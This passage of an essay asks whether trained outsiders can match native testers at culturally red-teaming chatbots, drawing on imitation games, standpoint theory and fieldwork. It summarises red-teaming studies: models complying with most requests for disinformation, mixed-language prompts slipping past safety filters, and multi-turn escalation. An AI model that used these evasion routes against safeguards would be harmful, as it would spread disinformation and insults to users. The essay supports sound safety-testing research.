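The people in Rotterdam who pretended to be Christians shared a country and a language with the real Christians and still failed to pass, apparently because the two groups seldom mixed. If that is the reason, speaking good Indonesian and living in Jakarta won't be enough for a tester who spends her days with other foreigners.

But neighbours may also do worse than a determined outsider, since they often have no reason to learn. Cosgrove (2024), in *The iterative survey adaptation of the Imitation Game*, notes that some games have paired groups that "co-exist but have no overt need to understand one another", such as people with and without type 1 diabetes. A student in Rotterdam can ignore orthodox Protestants. A tester who has to know what offends them can go to their villages, ask questions and come back with better ones, as Collins did with the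 physicists. The cultural games mostly measure what people pick up without trying, so players' failures in them are weak evidence about what deliberate study can achieve.

Passing may also be too easy in a large and varied culture. Almost any answer about family life would be true of some Indonesians, so an outsider might pass as "an Indonesian" for the same reason that a believer passes as an unbeliever. A developer would learn more from a game about one district, where people agree on what it means to give an old man a seat by the stove.

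The Helsinki transcripts also give a reason to be careful about how natives vet testers. Judges were drawn to players who agreed with them, and one wrote that she could identify with such a player. Another decided early on which player was the pretender and did not change her mind when that player gave the answer about grace that she expected from a Christian. She supposed the player was an unbeliever who knew Christianity well. She happened to be right, but the same habit would lead a judge to reject a real Christian with unusual opinions. Natives who vet outsiders for red-teaming should therefore judge whether the person understood a remark correctly, not whether she seems like one of them.

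A developer abroad would also need natives to explain the results. Collins and colleagues note that interpreting what players wrote takes more native understanding than producing the numbers. The Cardiff team could calculate the Rotterdam pass rate alone, but they needed a Dutch colleague to suggest why it was so low.

### A game for trained outsiders

A direct test would include people who had deliberately learned a culture among the pretenders. Natives of one Indonesian district would write the questions and judge the answers. Three groups of Norwegians with equally good Indonesian would pose as natives. One group would have lived in the district for five years, another would have talked with its people by video call from Oslo for five years, and the third would have had no contact with it. An editor would correct grammatical mistakes, as the organisers did for style in Collins's first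 test. Indonesians from another island would also pose as natives of the district, because a developer would probably accept them as native testers without question.

If the callers from Oslo score higher than the Norwegians with no contact, then talking with members of the culture teaches something beyond the language, and if the residents score higher than the callers, living there teaches something more. Questions about childhood would need a separate score. Afterwards, the same people should try to identify insults in chatbot answers.

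Finding enough players would be the hard part. The Cardiff team's rule of thumb is that each group needs about 200 conversations, and hardly any district in Indonesia can have 200 Norwegians who have studied it for five years. Twenty people could each answer ten sets of questions, but answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so the result would be less certain than with 200 separate pretenders.

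None of the cultural games above included pretenders who had set out to learn the other group's ways. The closest anyone seems to have come is Collins's own test, in which one trained outsider tried to pass as a member of a profession rather than a culture. A developer that already employs near-native testers, as *CulturALL* did, could start with a small cultural version using its own staff.

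## What natives have that learning may not supply

Suppose that a Norwegian won such a game and could answer any question about the district as well as someone who grew up there. A defender of native testers could accept the result and still prefer the native, who has advantages that the Norwegian could lack despite all that knowledge. The native winces at the toast about the seat by the stove before she has thought about it. She knows how much the phrase hurts because an aunt once told her, in confidence, what it did to her uncle. Other people from the district believe her when she tells them that the chatbot insulted an old man. Her own father may be the next man to hear that toast.

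The argument that natives have something learning may not supply is stronger than the claim that outsiders cannot learn a culture, because it concerns what natives have besides knowledge. Two bodies of theory are relevant to it.

### Insiders and outsiders

Around 1970, some scholars in the United States were calling for a "black social science". In *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), the American sociologist Robert Merton took their argument as the model for similar ones based on sex, age, religion or nationality. He observed that when social conflict deepens, groups become more conscious of themselves and their members tend to claim "unique or privileged access" to certain kinds of knowledge. He called this the Insider doctrine, which includes the claim that Outsiders have a "structurally imposed incapacity" for such knowledge, meaning that their place in society keeps them from acquiring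 it.

Natives might have unique access to the meaning of an insult, in which case no outsider can ever learn it. If their access is only privileged, an outsider can learn it but has more to learn than a native does.

Merton also describes the opposite Outsider doctrine, that detachment lets people see what members cannot. A developer relies on this doctrine when asking a foreigner to judge jokes about an election because she supports none of the parties.

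Merton considered both doctrines inadequate when they rest on a single status, because everyone holds many statuses at once. An accountant in Jakarta may also be a Muslim, a mother and a woman in her fifties, and each makes her an insider to some people and an outsider to others. If people had to share a sex or an age to understand one another, she could not understand her own son. He also agreed with the sociologist Max Weber that one need not be Caesar to understand Caesar, in a remark reprinted in Rogers State University's *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*.

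The argument weakens the claim of privileged access much less. Growing up in a country is only one status, but it comes with a first language, a school system and years of television, so a developer can use it as a fairly good, though not conclusive, guide to what a person will understand.

### What standpoint theory claims

Feminist thinkers developed standpoint theory in the 1970s and 1980s, partly from Marxist ideas about what workers can see that owners cannot. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, the main claims of the theory's supporters are that knowledge depends on the knower's position in society, that marginalised groups are in positions that make it "more possible" for them to be aware of certain things and ask certain questions, and that research, particularly on power, should begin with the lives of these groups.

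An Indonesian maid in Hong Kong probably knows which polite phrase her employer uses before docking her wages. The employer, who grew up in Hong Kong, may never have noticed using it. If a chatbot put the phrase in a letter to domestic staff, the maid would be more likely than her employer to catch the threat, although she is the outsider. Standpoint theory favours people who bear a harm, so it supports hiring natives as testers only where natives bear it.

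The theory also does not hold that suffering a harm is enough to understand it. In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, Toole (2023) defends the view that people can gain some advantage in knowledge from being powerless. Toole divides the theory into three theses: the situated knowledge thesis explains why social disadvantage might bring this advantage, the epistemic privilege thesis states that it does, and the achievement thesis explains how a person reaches the privileged standpoint. The maid's position gives her the chance to work out how employers threaten staff, but she still has to work it out, perhaps by comparing experiences with other maids.

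According to *Why Standpoint Matters*, everyone in the debate over standpoint theory accepts that a workable version must not assume that social groups have fixed essences, or that people in marginal positions automatically know more. *Standpoint Then and Now* describes one interpretation on which a standpoint is a set of theories, beliefs, explanations or skills that help a group reach its social and political goals. On this interpretation, a standpoint has to be achieved, because nobody is born with a set of theories.

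If a standpoint is something people achieve, perhaps others can achieve it too. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, criticises what she calls the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis, which sets strong limits on what socially dominant people can know about oppression they do not experience. She thinks the thesis is implausible and an "excuse for ignorance and silence", and that many standpoint theorists are implicitly committed to it. To avoid supporting it, Tilton argues, they must accept that men can achieve feminist standpoints and that white women can achieve black feminist ones. A safety team could easily make the same excuse, because if only Hausa speakers can know what harms Hausa speakers, nobody else on the team has any reason to find out.

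Even if men can achieve a feminist standpoint, how many do and how long it takes them are separate questions. Someone who has suffered an insult encounters the evidence without choosing to, while others must look for it. Standpoint theory therefore gives some support to the claim that people who bear a harm usually know more about it, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody else can learn.

### Noticing without a prompt

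The tester had no reason to suspect the toast. A native's readiness to suspect such things is a form of knowledge that a list of insults would not contain. Madeline Ward's doctoral thesis in philosophy, summarised in Georgetown University's *Dissertation Defense*, extends standpoint theory to intuitions and "attunements to the world". Ward counts some marginalised people as experts in areas that include social scripts, the moves people expect of one another in a familiar situation. A retirement toast follows a script, and someone who has sat through thirty of them notices at once when a line is wrong.

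Kirin Narayan, an anthropologist with an Indian father and a German-American mother, grew up in Bombay. In *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?* (1993), she recalls that on childhood visits to Nasik, her father's home town, she knew not to touch the Brahman cook as he bent over to fill the plates, but could not have explained this in terms of purity and pollution. She had learned the rule by being around people who kept it. An outsider can learn it the same way, but the native has the advantage of starting as a small child.

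The same childhood shows what natives can miss. Narayan knew that people often shouted at servants and that her girl cousins ate after the boys, but she did not call this social inequality or gender hierarchy. She thought caste was an unchangeable fact until she studied anthropology. Natives quickly notice when someone breaks a custom, but they can easily overlook harm caused by the custom itself. If a chatbot planned a family dinner at which the girls ate last, a Norwegian would probably notice the order, while a native who grew up with the practice might check only whether the dishes suited the occasion. It is up to the people concerned to debate whether the practice harms girls, but they can do so only if somebody flags it.

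Perlman, in *The Value of Interactional Expertise*, makes a similar point about professions. People who know a field's language but never trained in it have not absorbed its norms, so they can ask why its members do things a certain way. Perlman quotes the designer Paula Scher, who says that too much experience can hurt because "you understand the expectations too well". Perlman offers no data for this, and outsiders can lose this advantage as they learn a culture. An outsider who has spent five years learning to wince at the remark about the stove has also grown used to many other things, and may no longer be surprised by the line about the girls. A team that wants both fluency and surprise probably needs a long-term resident and a newcomer as well as natives. Natives can recover some of the surprise too, as Narayan did by studying her own society.

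### Access to private talk

People say things among friends that they would never say to a stranger or post online. A tester may be able to learn what one village calls the next only by hearing it from friends. Natives have relationships that give them access to this kind of talk, and many of these relationships are inherited, so outsiders cannot acquire them. In Nasik, the holy man whose storytelling Narayan was studying introduced her to elderly gentlemen who visited him as the granddaughter of a man who had built a well-known house there.

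Yet many natives don't have these relationships either. In the 1940s M. N. Srinivas, one of India's most respected anthropologists, set out to study a village in Mysore, the region his own family came from. A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, his teacher at Oxford, wrote that Srinivas understood Indian ways of thought as a European could hardly hope to, even after many years. But Narayan recounts how the villagers, who respected Srinivas as a guest, worked together to hide unpleasant "incidents" from him. These involved sex, money and vendettas, which a red-teamer would want to hear about. He was a Brahman from the city, and the headman once told him off for shaving after a ritual bath instead of before it. Srinivas wrote that he realised only in the village how far he and his family had moved away from tradition.

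The anthropologist Paul Stoller had no family ties to the Songhay of Niger, but over repeated visits he gained entry to their worlds of sorcery and possession, which are closed even to Songhay who have not been admitted. Returning also made him confront his earlier misinterpretations. His teacher, Adamu Jenitongo, told him that to understand the Songhay "you will have to grow old with us". Narayan argues that during long fieldwork people generally become less formal and share matters they usually keep for insiders. Stoller and Srinivas are only two cases, and many foreigners have surely stayed for years without learning any secrets. But the two cases show that an outsider can gain such access and that a native can lack it.

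Access can also pass from one person to another. When Narayan went to the Himalayan foothills to record women's songs, one of her advantages was that her mother had settled there. Narayan was the native, but she benefited from the ties of her foreign-born mother, who had by then lived in India for more than forty years. Similarly, an outsider with two or three frank friends in a district might hear more of its private talk than a native who left at eighteen and phones her parents once a week.

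### Whom people believe

A tester's verdict does little good if people don't accept it. Whether they do depends partly on what she knows and partly on how they see her, and they may trust her much more or less than her knowledge warrants.

Henriksson's *Att passera som svensk(språkig)* draws on interviews with 27 young Finland-Swedes who moved to Sweden and on 20 written replies to a questionnaire. Many of the young people felt that they shared a culture with the Swedes. But after a year in Sweden, Sonja was still being praised for learning Swedish so well and had to explain that it was her mother tongue. Others corrected her prepositions. Anton, who received the same compliment, answered that Swedish was the only language he knew and that the other person spoke it quite well too.

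Some of the difference between the two groups is real. In Sweden *jag kommer nog* means "I'll probably come", and in Finland it means "I'll certainly come", so a Finland-Swede could easily misjudge a promise that a chatbot made to a customer in Stockholm. But Henriksson also describes a woman whose listeners evidently understood her but still treated her as foreign, remarking that she was using "that word again". The study relies on the migrants' accounts of these encounters, and the Swedes might have described them differently.

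Even people who grew up in a country may not get this acceptance. One of the migrants, Vilma, compared herself with Swedes whose parents came from Somalia. They speak perfect Swedish, but people see them as immigrants, while nobody takes Vilma for an immigrant until she starts to talk. Someone who went to school in Gothenburg and has Somali parents is a native by any sensible definition, and a better judge than Vilma of how people there talk.

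People born in a community may still not be believed outside it. Marker (2018), in *Indigenous Voice Community and Epistemic Violence*, recalls Rigoberta Menchú, an indigenous Guatemalan woman who told an anthropologist about the army's atrocities against her people. Other anthropologists then attacked the truth of her account. Marker regards this as an old experience for indigenous people, whose questioners have the power to decide what counts as legitimate inquiry.

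Outsiders who have learned a practice through talk can struggle to get credit for what they know. Perlman points out that both the imitation game and the looser test of interacting "interestingly" need a practitioner as judge, so lay people must rely on practitioners to vouch for someone's interactional expertise. Practitioners may overrate their own training and undervalue the interactional expert's, especially if she comes from a marginalised group. Perlman concedes that their view may be partly reasonable, since practitioners shape the language she is trying to master. Perlman also suggests that interactional experts could come to overrate themselves, citing interviews with advertising copywriters in New York, several of whom saw themselves as an elite.

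A developer in Oslo is in the position of Perlman's lay person. He cannot tell an outsider who understands Indonesia from one who only sounds as if she does, so he goes by birthplace, and then he may believe the native about everything. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, define deference as recognising that someone else is better placed to investigate or answer a question, and then accepting their judgement as one's own. This is sensible if the person is better placed. In an essay for the magazine The Philosopher, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a case where he was not. Under the rules as he and a woman called Helen both understood them, she was supposed to defer to him because of his race, about an experience that neither of them had had. He still calls practices of deference good ideas in many cases.

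So natives are more readily believed because of how others see them. An outsider can gain some of this trust if natives vouch for her, or if the developer records how often her verdicts agree with theirs. She is less likely to win over the public. People in the district might reject a foreigner's assurance that a chatbot treats their elders with respect, even if she is right, and learning more about the district would not necessarily help her persuade them.

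### Having a stake

A personal stake can mean a reason to care or a right to a say. Only the reason to care affects the quality of the work, since the right does not depend on skill. A tester whose father might hear a toast the AI wrote will probably read the fortieth answer of the day more carefully than a tester with no such stake.

*Denaturalizing Ethnographic Epistemology* recounts a related argument that anthropologists have made for "native voice", that native anthropologists might speak "from" their own people instead of "for" them. Supporters also expected better communication and greater legitimacy. The objection is that treating local expertise as the cure for white domination leaves the opposition between white people and "natives" largely intact.

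Outsiders can gain a stake in a culture. Someone who marries in Jakarta and raises children there has as much reason to worry about what a chatbot tells Indonesian teenagers as the family next door. A native who emigrated long ago may have less. Outsiders can also gain the right to a say by becoming citizens.

Caring a great deal about the result can also distort a tester's judgement. A supporter of one party may flag every joke about her own leader and let through jokes about his rival. This is the best argument for using detached outsiders, but outsiders have interests too. The holy man in Nasik, whom Narayan called Swamiji, once challenged her for recording his words "to do a business". A foreign tester whose employer wants to launch the system next month is open to the same suspicion. Narayan thinks what matters most is the quality of a researcher's relations with the people she describes,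 including whether she accepts that they may criticise her work.

### Which natives

All these advantages vary among natives. Narayan asks who "the native" is in the phrase "the native's point of view", since people differ by age and sex in even the simplest societies. She learned more about Indian village life, regional differences and tribal groups from anthropology than from her upbringing in the city. With a bright barber in Nasik who wore stained clothes, she felt ashamed of the opportunities her class had given her. In the foothills, the same women introduced her as a local, a visitor from Bombay or, at weddings, a guest from America, depending on the occasion.

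Rogers and Hoover (2010), in *Outsiders/Within and In/Outsiders*, quote Nancy Naples's remark that the distinction between insiders and outsiders masks differences of power and experience. This matters for recruitment because the natives a developer can easily hire are unlikely to be typical. They tend to be young, urban and good at English, like the students from a leading university who tested models for *SEA-SafeguardBench*. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) reports Táíwò's complaint that deferring to marginalised people gives disproportionate power to the elite among them. A student from a wealthy Jakarta family may never have seen the phrases moneylenders send to market traders, and may have picked up her own class's contempt for the traders without noticing.

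What natives know similarly varies with age and faith. A twenty-year-old may never have heard the remark about the stove, and a seventy-year-old may not know what his grandson's friends mean by an emoji. An Indonesian Muslim from Java could well miss a slur that Christians in the east of the country have heard since school. A foreign priest who has served there for fifteen years might be better at testing for it.

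A tester's birthplace is still some evidence of what she knows. The student from Jakarta has watched the same news as the market traders and sat the same school exams as their children, and she will usually understand them better than a Norwegian with a good textbook. But her advantage is largest in what the whole country shares, and it shrinks where people of different classes, regions, generations or faiths seldom talk to each other. An advertisement for "native Indonesian testers" does not account for these divisions, so a developer worried about messages from moneylenders would do better to advertise for someone who has worked in a market.

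## What each step of red-teaming requires, and how outsiders and natives compare

Who a developer should look for also depends on the task. Red-teaming involves choosing which harms to test for, writing the prompts, keeping the conversation going, judging the answers and rating how serious each fault is. An outsider may do one of these well and another badly. Some of her mistakes will be obvious to her colleagues, but others may go unnoticed and uncorrected.

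In practice, the alternative to a native may often be someone who has never studied the culture. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people in eight countries who had built or reused collections of red-teaming prompts. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. None had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science, though a few had worked with such experts on other projects, such as drug discovery. The interviewers recruited through published collections and only three interviewees came from industry, so the study is weak evidence about large companies. Microsoft's testers, for example, write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that they are drawing up some of their guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

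### Choosing the harms

To choose the harms, a tester has to know what people in the culture fear and resent, and who usually gets hurt. Ten of the 22 practitioners reused existing collections, so they generally adopted someone else's list of harms. Another practitioner built a collection about social stigmas by asking people and reading papers. His team then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States.

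Such lists can leave out harms that are obvious locally. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states, where more than 500 students tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures. Some of the pictures the students reported fit no standard category. A student in Punjab objected to a man cutting his nails on a Thursday. Another in Karnataka objected to a monitor lizard inside a house, which is considered bad luck, and one in Ghana objected to Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, which breaks a taboo.

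An outsider drawing up a list in Oslo would probably not think of omens. She would write no prompts about them, so her results wouldn't show any problem with them. This mistake is the hardest to notice afterwards but one of the easiest to prevent, because a few natives could read the list in an afternoon and point out that omens were missing. Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a model should do about a picture of an omen, but a developer can't consider that question until somebody raises it.

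Natives leave things out too, as with the dinner where the girls eat last. They also need a way to report what they know. The image study's form had an "Other" option with space for comments. Students in Ghana and Punjab added comments to more than a fifth of their submissions, but students in Nigeria did so for only 0.3 per cent, too few for the researchers to analyse.

### Writing the prompts

A good prompt sounds like something a local person might type and concerns something local people care about. An outsider may instead write a correct but stilted question that nobody there would ask. When the chatbot gives a harmless answer, she records the system as safe, though the prompt was a poor test. A native who read her prompts would quickly spot the stilted ones, and reading prompts takes much less time than writing them.

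Local writing can supply much of the content. Cuevas and colleagues sorted their fact-checking articles from India and the United States into 501 groups of related false claims. For each group, a language model drew a diagram of how the people, places and organisations in the claims were connected, then used it to write a request for a new piece of disinformation. The researchers sent requests to four models, including GPT-4o, which complied with 69 per cent of requests based on a single article, 86 per cent of those based on a whole group, and 90 per cent of those that also used the diagram. Single articles worked best only on the smallest model.

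In the study, none of the five people named most often in the Indian claims were among the top five in the American claims. Within each country, however, articles in different languages named many of the same people. A Norwegian who reads English but not Hindi could therefore learn from Indian fact-checkers whom the rumours are about.

However, every version of the test drew on local articles, so the study doesn't show how much worse a tester would do without them. Local fact-checkers had written those articles, and a team member who knew the language and culture read every generated request and picked out those that were incoherent or not really misinformation. The team included a journalist with more than ten years' experience of fact-checking in India. Fact-checkers also write only about public claims that somebody can disprove. The remark about the stove is not a false claim, so no fact-checker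 would write about it. Reading fact-checks teaches an outsider a lot about politics and rumours, but much less about manners, jokes or the insults people use in private.

Prompts also need the right mixture of languages. In many countries people switch between English and a local language mid-sentence. Rastogi and colleagues ran two safety filters on prompts that mixed languages this way and on their English translations. Of the prompts that each filter flagged in English, one filter let through about 39 per cent in the mixed version and the other about 25 per cent. An outsider who learned Hausa from a textbook might write only in Hausa and never discover this weakness.

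### Continuing the conversation

Nineteen of the 22 practitioners in the interview study skipped this step and tested one question and one answer at a time. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues consider this a serious gap and cite research in which some models became 71 per cent more vulnerable after five exchanges in English.

To keep a conversation going, a tester has to see what the last answer makes possible, much as Collins saw that Barish's argument about the longer arms depended on how the machines were set up. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for a letter to a cousin who owes money, and the draft ends by asking after the cousin's mother. An outsider might see a polite letter and move on, while a native might wonder whether the question is kind or the beginning of a threat, and ask for a firmer version to find out.

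Her mistake would be hard to find later, because the transcript would contain a reasonable request and a harmless letter, with no sign that she should have asked another question. To notice it, a native would have to read the transcript and think about what she herself would have typed next.

A long conversation can also bring up material that nobody prepared for. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory language in Bangla, annotators scored how far each long conversation escalated, from 0 to 5, and recorded every case in which a model introduced an insult the tester had not used. A tester with a list of known insults could miss one that isn't on it.

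Text gives an outsider one advantage that Collins didn't have with Barish. She can look up a phrase or send it to a friend in Jakarta before she replies to the chatbot.

### Judging the answers

*JuICE* (2026) tests whether language models can spot cultural errors. For the test, 44 people from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in 1,050 chatbot answers, which were stories, ideas and everyday advice. One story set in Indonesia described the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace. To many Indonesians, especially Javanese, a sudden strong smell of jasmine suggests death or the presence of a spirit. An outsider who knew jasmine from soap and tea would probably have missed the error.

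Judges can miss a fault or flag something harmless, and the misses are harder to discover. If an outsider flags a harmless answer, the developer looks into it, a native says that it is fine, and the outsider learns from the correction. If she passes an insult, the developer does not find out until a user complains, and many users will not bother. A developer who reviews only the flagged answers will therefore see all her false alarms and none of her misses. A native can find some of these misses by also marking a random sample of the answers the outsider passed.

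*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* suggests that testers ask themselves, "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" This is a good question for a native. But until an outsider has learned to share natives' discomfort, hers comes from her own upbringing, so she may feel uneasy about a harmless joke and comfortable with a harmful toast.

Natives also disagree with one another, so one native's verdict is not enough to show that an outsider is wrong. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) had two native speakers of Yoruba and two of Nigerian Pidgin score every answer separately, and added a step to settle their disagreements. When Cuevas and colleagues checked a sample of their results by hand, one of the two reviewers for India was much stricter than the other, although the researchers had chosen both for their knowledge of India.

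*JuICE* kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed that it was one. This rule excludes mistaken complaints, but also errors that only one checker could recognise. *JuICE* acknowledges that its annotators may have missed faults outside their own experience. Most of them came from universities, and outside the United States nearly all were under 35.

Few of the practitioners in the interview study had got far enough to worry about this. Only eight of the 22 reported having people inspect the results, and most had no particular criteria for choosing those people. One described his judges as well educated, with a good understanding of English.

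### Rating severity

A tester who recognises an insult still has to judge how bad it is. An outsider tends to judge by the standards she grew up with. She may rate a swear word as serious because it would shock her mother, and the line about the stove as mild because it contains no rude words. A family in the district might laugh at the swear word but stop speaking because of the line about the stove.

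Natives can agree closely on such ratings. For *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, five native speakers of Bangla scored the offensiveness of each expression from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and the researchers judged the models' ratings against these scores. A developer could check an outsider's ratings the same way. Wrong ratings are probably the easiest of an outsider's mistakes to detect, as long as natives have rated some of the same material. However, the scores were for single expressions, and people might agree less about remarks whose offensiveness depends on who is speaking.

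Mistakes about severity matter because minor faults are common. The natives who worked on *JuICE* marked an average of 2.26 errors per answer and rated about a quarter of them as highly critical. A tester who cannot rank faults may give the developer a long list that doesn't show which ones are worst.

Severity also depends on what harm might follow. Cuevas and colleagues found groups of false claims about pyramids and aliens, which could do little harm, and others about religious and ethnic minorities, which could contribute to real conflict. An outsider can learn from newspapers which groups are in conflict, but will find it harder to tell which of two similar rumours would bring a crowd into the street. Natives from a peaceful part of the country may not know either.

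### Where working in text helps

A tester works with a text chatbot only by typing prompts and reading answers. She doesn't have to take part in the practices she asks about, such as hosting a wedding or bargaining in a market. If Collins and Evans are right that someone can learn to judge a practice by learning to talk about it, this work should suit someone who has learned that way unusually well.

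The argument is sound for much of the job, because a toast or an insult is itself talk. Working in writing also removes accent and gesture, which are hard for adults to learn, and lets the tester reread a sentence. The argument is less convincing for choosing which harms to test for, since a harm often happens after the user closes the chat, when she takes the advice or repeats the rumour. But people talk about these consequences too, and the outsider can ask about them.

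Text can also describe manual skills. Suppose a chatbot explains how to ferment fish in the local way but leaves out a step that keeps the food safe. Collins would expect someone who had talked with cooks for years to notice. Ribeiro's finding that interpreters learned more easily close to the steelmaking gives some reason to doubt this. People who have made the dish many times would be a safer choice. A native who has always bought it in a shop would be no better than an outsider, so experience making the dish matters more here than being a native.

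Speech is harder for an outsider. A voice assistant can pronounce every word of an apology correctly and still sound sarcastic, and the tester has to notice the sarcasm. Even the late learners of Swedish who could pass for Swedes fell short of natives in some part of the language. Such small differences may hardly matter when the tester is reading, but they could matter when the only clue is a rise in someone's voice.

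A tester judging pictures has to recognise things by sight. One image generator that Rastogi and colleagues tested was asked for an African man waving and drew him using his left hand, which people in one part of Ghana frown upon. A model asked for Indian children greeting their elders respectfully showed a child shaking hands, but the participant had expected the child to touch the elder's feet. A friend could explain either custom to an outsider in one sentence, but the outsider would still have to notice which hand the man was using.

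Judging other pictures takes more than a one-sentence description. Students in Karnataka complained that image generators dressed performers of Yakshagana, a local form of dance drama, in the costumes of generic classical dance. Few people could describe the right costume well enough for a stranger to recognise it, but someone who had watched a dozen performances would know it at once. An outsider would have to watch performances, in person or at least on video, but wouldn't have to perform. Someone who has learned about a culture only from conversation is therefore not suited to testing image generators, though an outsider who has lived in the place may be.

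### Comparisons of natives and outsiders

No published study appears to compare natives with outsiders who deliberately learned the culture, either at writing prompts or at judging answers. The closest evidence comes from outsiders with no such training.

*LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) studied how well foreigners recognise offensive comments from South Korean websites. Two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, first judged English translations of 16 comments that depended on Korean culture, without using a search engine. They could answer "offensive", "non-offensive" or "I don't know". Of their 32 answers, 18 were right, eight were "I don't know" and six were wrong.

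Both students answered "I don't know" to a comment that mentioned the Northwest Youth League, because they had never heard of it. But they marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive. Koreans widely condemn people who cooperated with Japanese colonial rule, and don't find the phrase offensive. The students could tell they were missing something when they saw an unfamiliar name, but not when they read a violent-sounding phrase whose every word they understood. If this is typical, untrained outsiders can report gaps in their factual knowledge much better than gaps in their understanding of how people in the culture feel.

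The researchers then wanted to know whether written background notes would help. A language model compiled the notes from web searches, explaining each comment's references without saying whether the comment was offensive.

| Who judged | What they judged | Background notes | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outsiders | 16 comments that depend on Korean culture | no | 56% |
| Three outsiders | 12 hand-picked comments | no | 22% |
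| The same three outsiders | the same 12 comments again | yes | 61% |
| Three outsiders | 28 comments on which automated judges had disagreed | yes | 73% |
| 1,749 Koreans | a collection of about 40,000 comments | no | 89% |

The rise from 22 to 61 per cent suggests that notes help a great deal, although there were only 12 outsiders and they were seeing the comments for the second time. The 22 per cent is worse than guessing, presumably because "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer.

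The gap between 73 and 89 per cent is harder to interpret, because the comparison makes the outsiders look worse than they were. Park and colleagues warn that the outsiders judged a selection of difficult comments, while the Koreans' average covers the whole collection. The outsiders also read the comments in English translation, and English was not their first language.

The scoring also makes the Koreans look better than they were. Three Koreans judged each comment, and the researchers took the majority's verdict as the right answer, so each person's vote helped decide what was right. Three people judging by coin toss would each match the majority 75 per cent of the time, because that happens whenever at least one of the other two coins lands the same way. An average of 89 per cent implies that the three Koreans split two to one on about a third of the comments, so two chosen at random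 would have agreed only about 78 per cent of the time.

This doesn't mean that the outsiders were nearly as good, because nobody knows how Koreans would have done on the 28 difficult comments. A fair comparison would give both groups the same comments and include outsiders who speak Korean and have lived in Korea, since people who cannot read the language show little about what study can achieve. One of the three untrained outsiders got 82 per cent of the difficult comments right, and the other two got 68 per cent.

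In the image study, Rastogi and colleagues compared their students' prompts with those of an online crowd, more than half of it from North America, that had taken part in a similar challenge. The students submitted about 20,500 different prompts and the crowd about 2,400, and only 83 prompts appeared in both sets. The students' prompts covered between 25 and 55 languages in each region, compared with 21 for the crowd, and referred more often to food, rituals and local places.

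The study wasn't designed to test whether natives find what outsiders miss. The students had workshops, daily supervision and weekly feedback, and the crowd had none of these. Much of the crowd's distinctive material came from a single participant. A culturally specific term appeared in 74 per cent of the crowd's prompts and 58 per cent of the students'. Nobody asked the crowd to test for harm in Ghana or Punjab, so its prompts don't show how well it would have done at that.

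### What a second tester adds

These studies score people individually, but a developer who can afford two testers needs to know how many faults they will find together. A tester who finds fewer faults can still be the better second choice if she finds ones the first tester misses. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a native and an outsider test the same chatbot separately. The native finds 80 faults and the outsider finds 60, including 50 that both find. Together they find 80 + 60 − 50 = 90 faults.

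The overlap also gives an estimate of the chatbot's total number of faults. The native caught 50 of the 60 faults the outsider found, or five-sixths. If she caught the same share of all the faults, her 80 are five-sixths of the total, which would be 96. The formula multiplies the two testers' counts and divides by the overlap, so 60 × 80 ÷ 50 = 96. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking a first catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second.

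Now suppose the developer had hired a second native instead of the outsider. She also finds 80 faults, but the first native had already found 72 of them.

| Testers | Faults in common | Faults found together | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native and outsider | 50 | 90 | 96 |
| Two natives | 72 | 88 | 89 |

The second native finds 20 more faults than the outsider but adds only eight that the first native missed, while the outsider adds ten. Natives who grew up in the same place find the same remarks offensive and overlook the same customs, so the second native repeats much of the first's work. The outsider misses many of the offensive remarks, but she may notice a custom the natives overlook, such as girls eating last at dinner.

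The estimate also comes out too low when testers share blind spots. The two natives would conclude that the chatbot has about 89 faults and that they have found nearly all of them, but the native and the outsider have already found 90. The formula assumes that whether one tester catches a fault doesn't depend on whether the other does. When both tend to miss the same faults, most of the faults they do find are on both lists, and this large overlap lowers the estimate.

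The figure of 96 may be too low for the same reason. If the chatbot had another 20 faults that neither the native nor the outsider could see, such as insults used only among fishermen, their lists and the estimate would stay the same. The estimate can also be too high if the two testers concentrate on different kinds of fault, because their lists then overlap less than chance would produce.

The faults also have to be real, because a harmless answer that the outsider wrongly flags looks like a fault only she could find. It makes her contribution look larger and inflates the estimated total. A native should therefore check her ten extra faults, preferably after the outsider has explained each one, since people can often recognise a fault they would not have spotted themselves.

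Nobody has published overlaps of this kind for natives and trained outsiders, so the example shows only that a weaker tester can add more, not that she usually does. A developer can easily measure the overlap by having candidates test the same system separately for a day. The developer might find that a second native adds more than the outsider. In this example, that happens if the second native finds 80 faults and shares fewer than 70 of them with the first, as someone from another island, class or religion might well do.

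## Language models as a shortcut to cultural knowledge

An outsider in Oslo who has no frank friend in Jakarta can still ask a chatbot what a phrase means, at any hour and as often as she needs, without embarrassment. If this taught her what natives know, the five years that *CulturALL* required of its near-native annotators might shrink to months. Some evidence suggests that models help with facts. The foreigners who judged Korean comments did much better once they had background notes that a language model had compiled from the web. But those notes explained names and events, and an outsider also has to learn how people in the culture would feel about a remark.

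### Why Collins thinks that models are not socialised

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, denies that learning from the internet is socialisation, which means learning a group's ways among its members. He accepts that language models come closer to socialisation than any earlier AI, because they learn the patterns of human language instead of following rules that programmers wrote.

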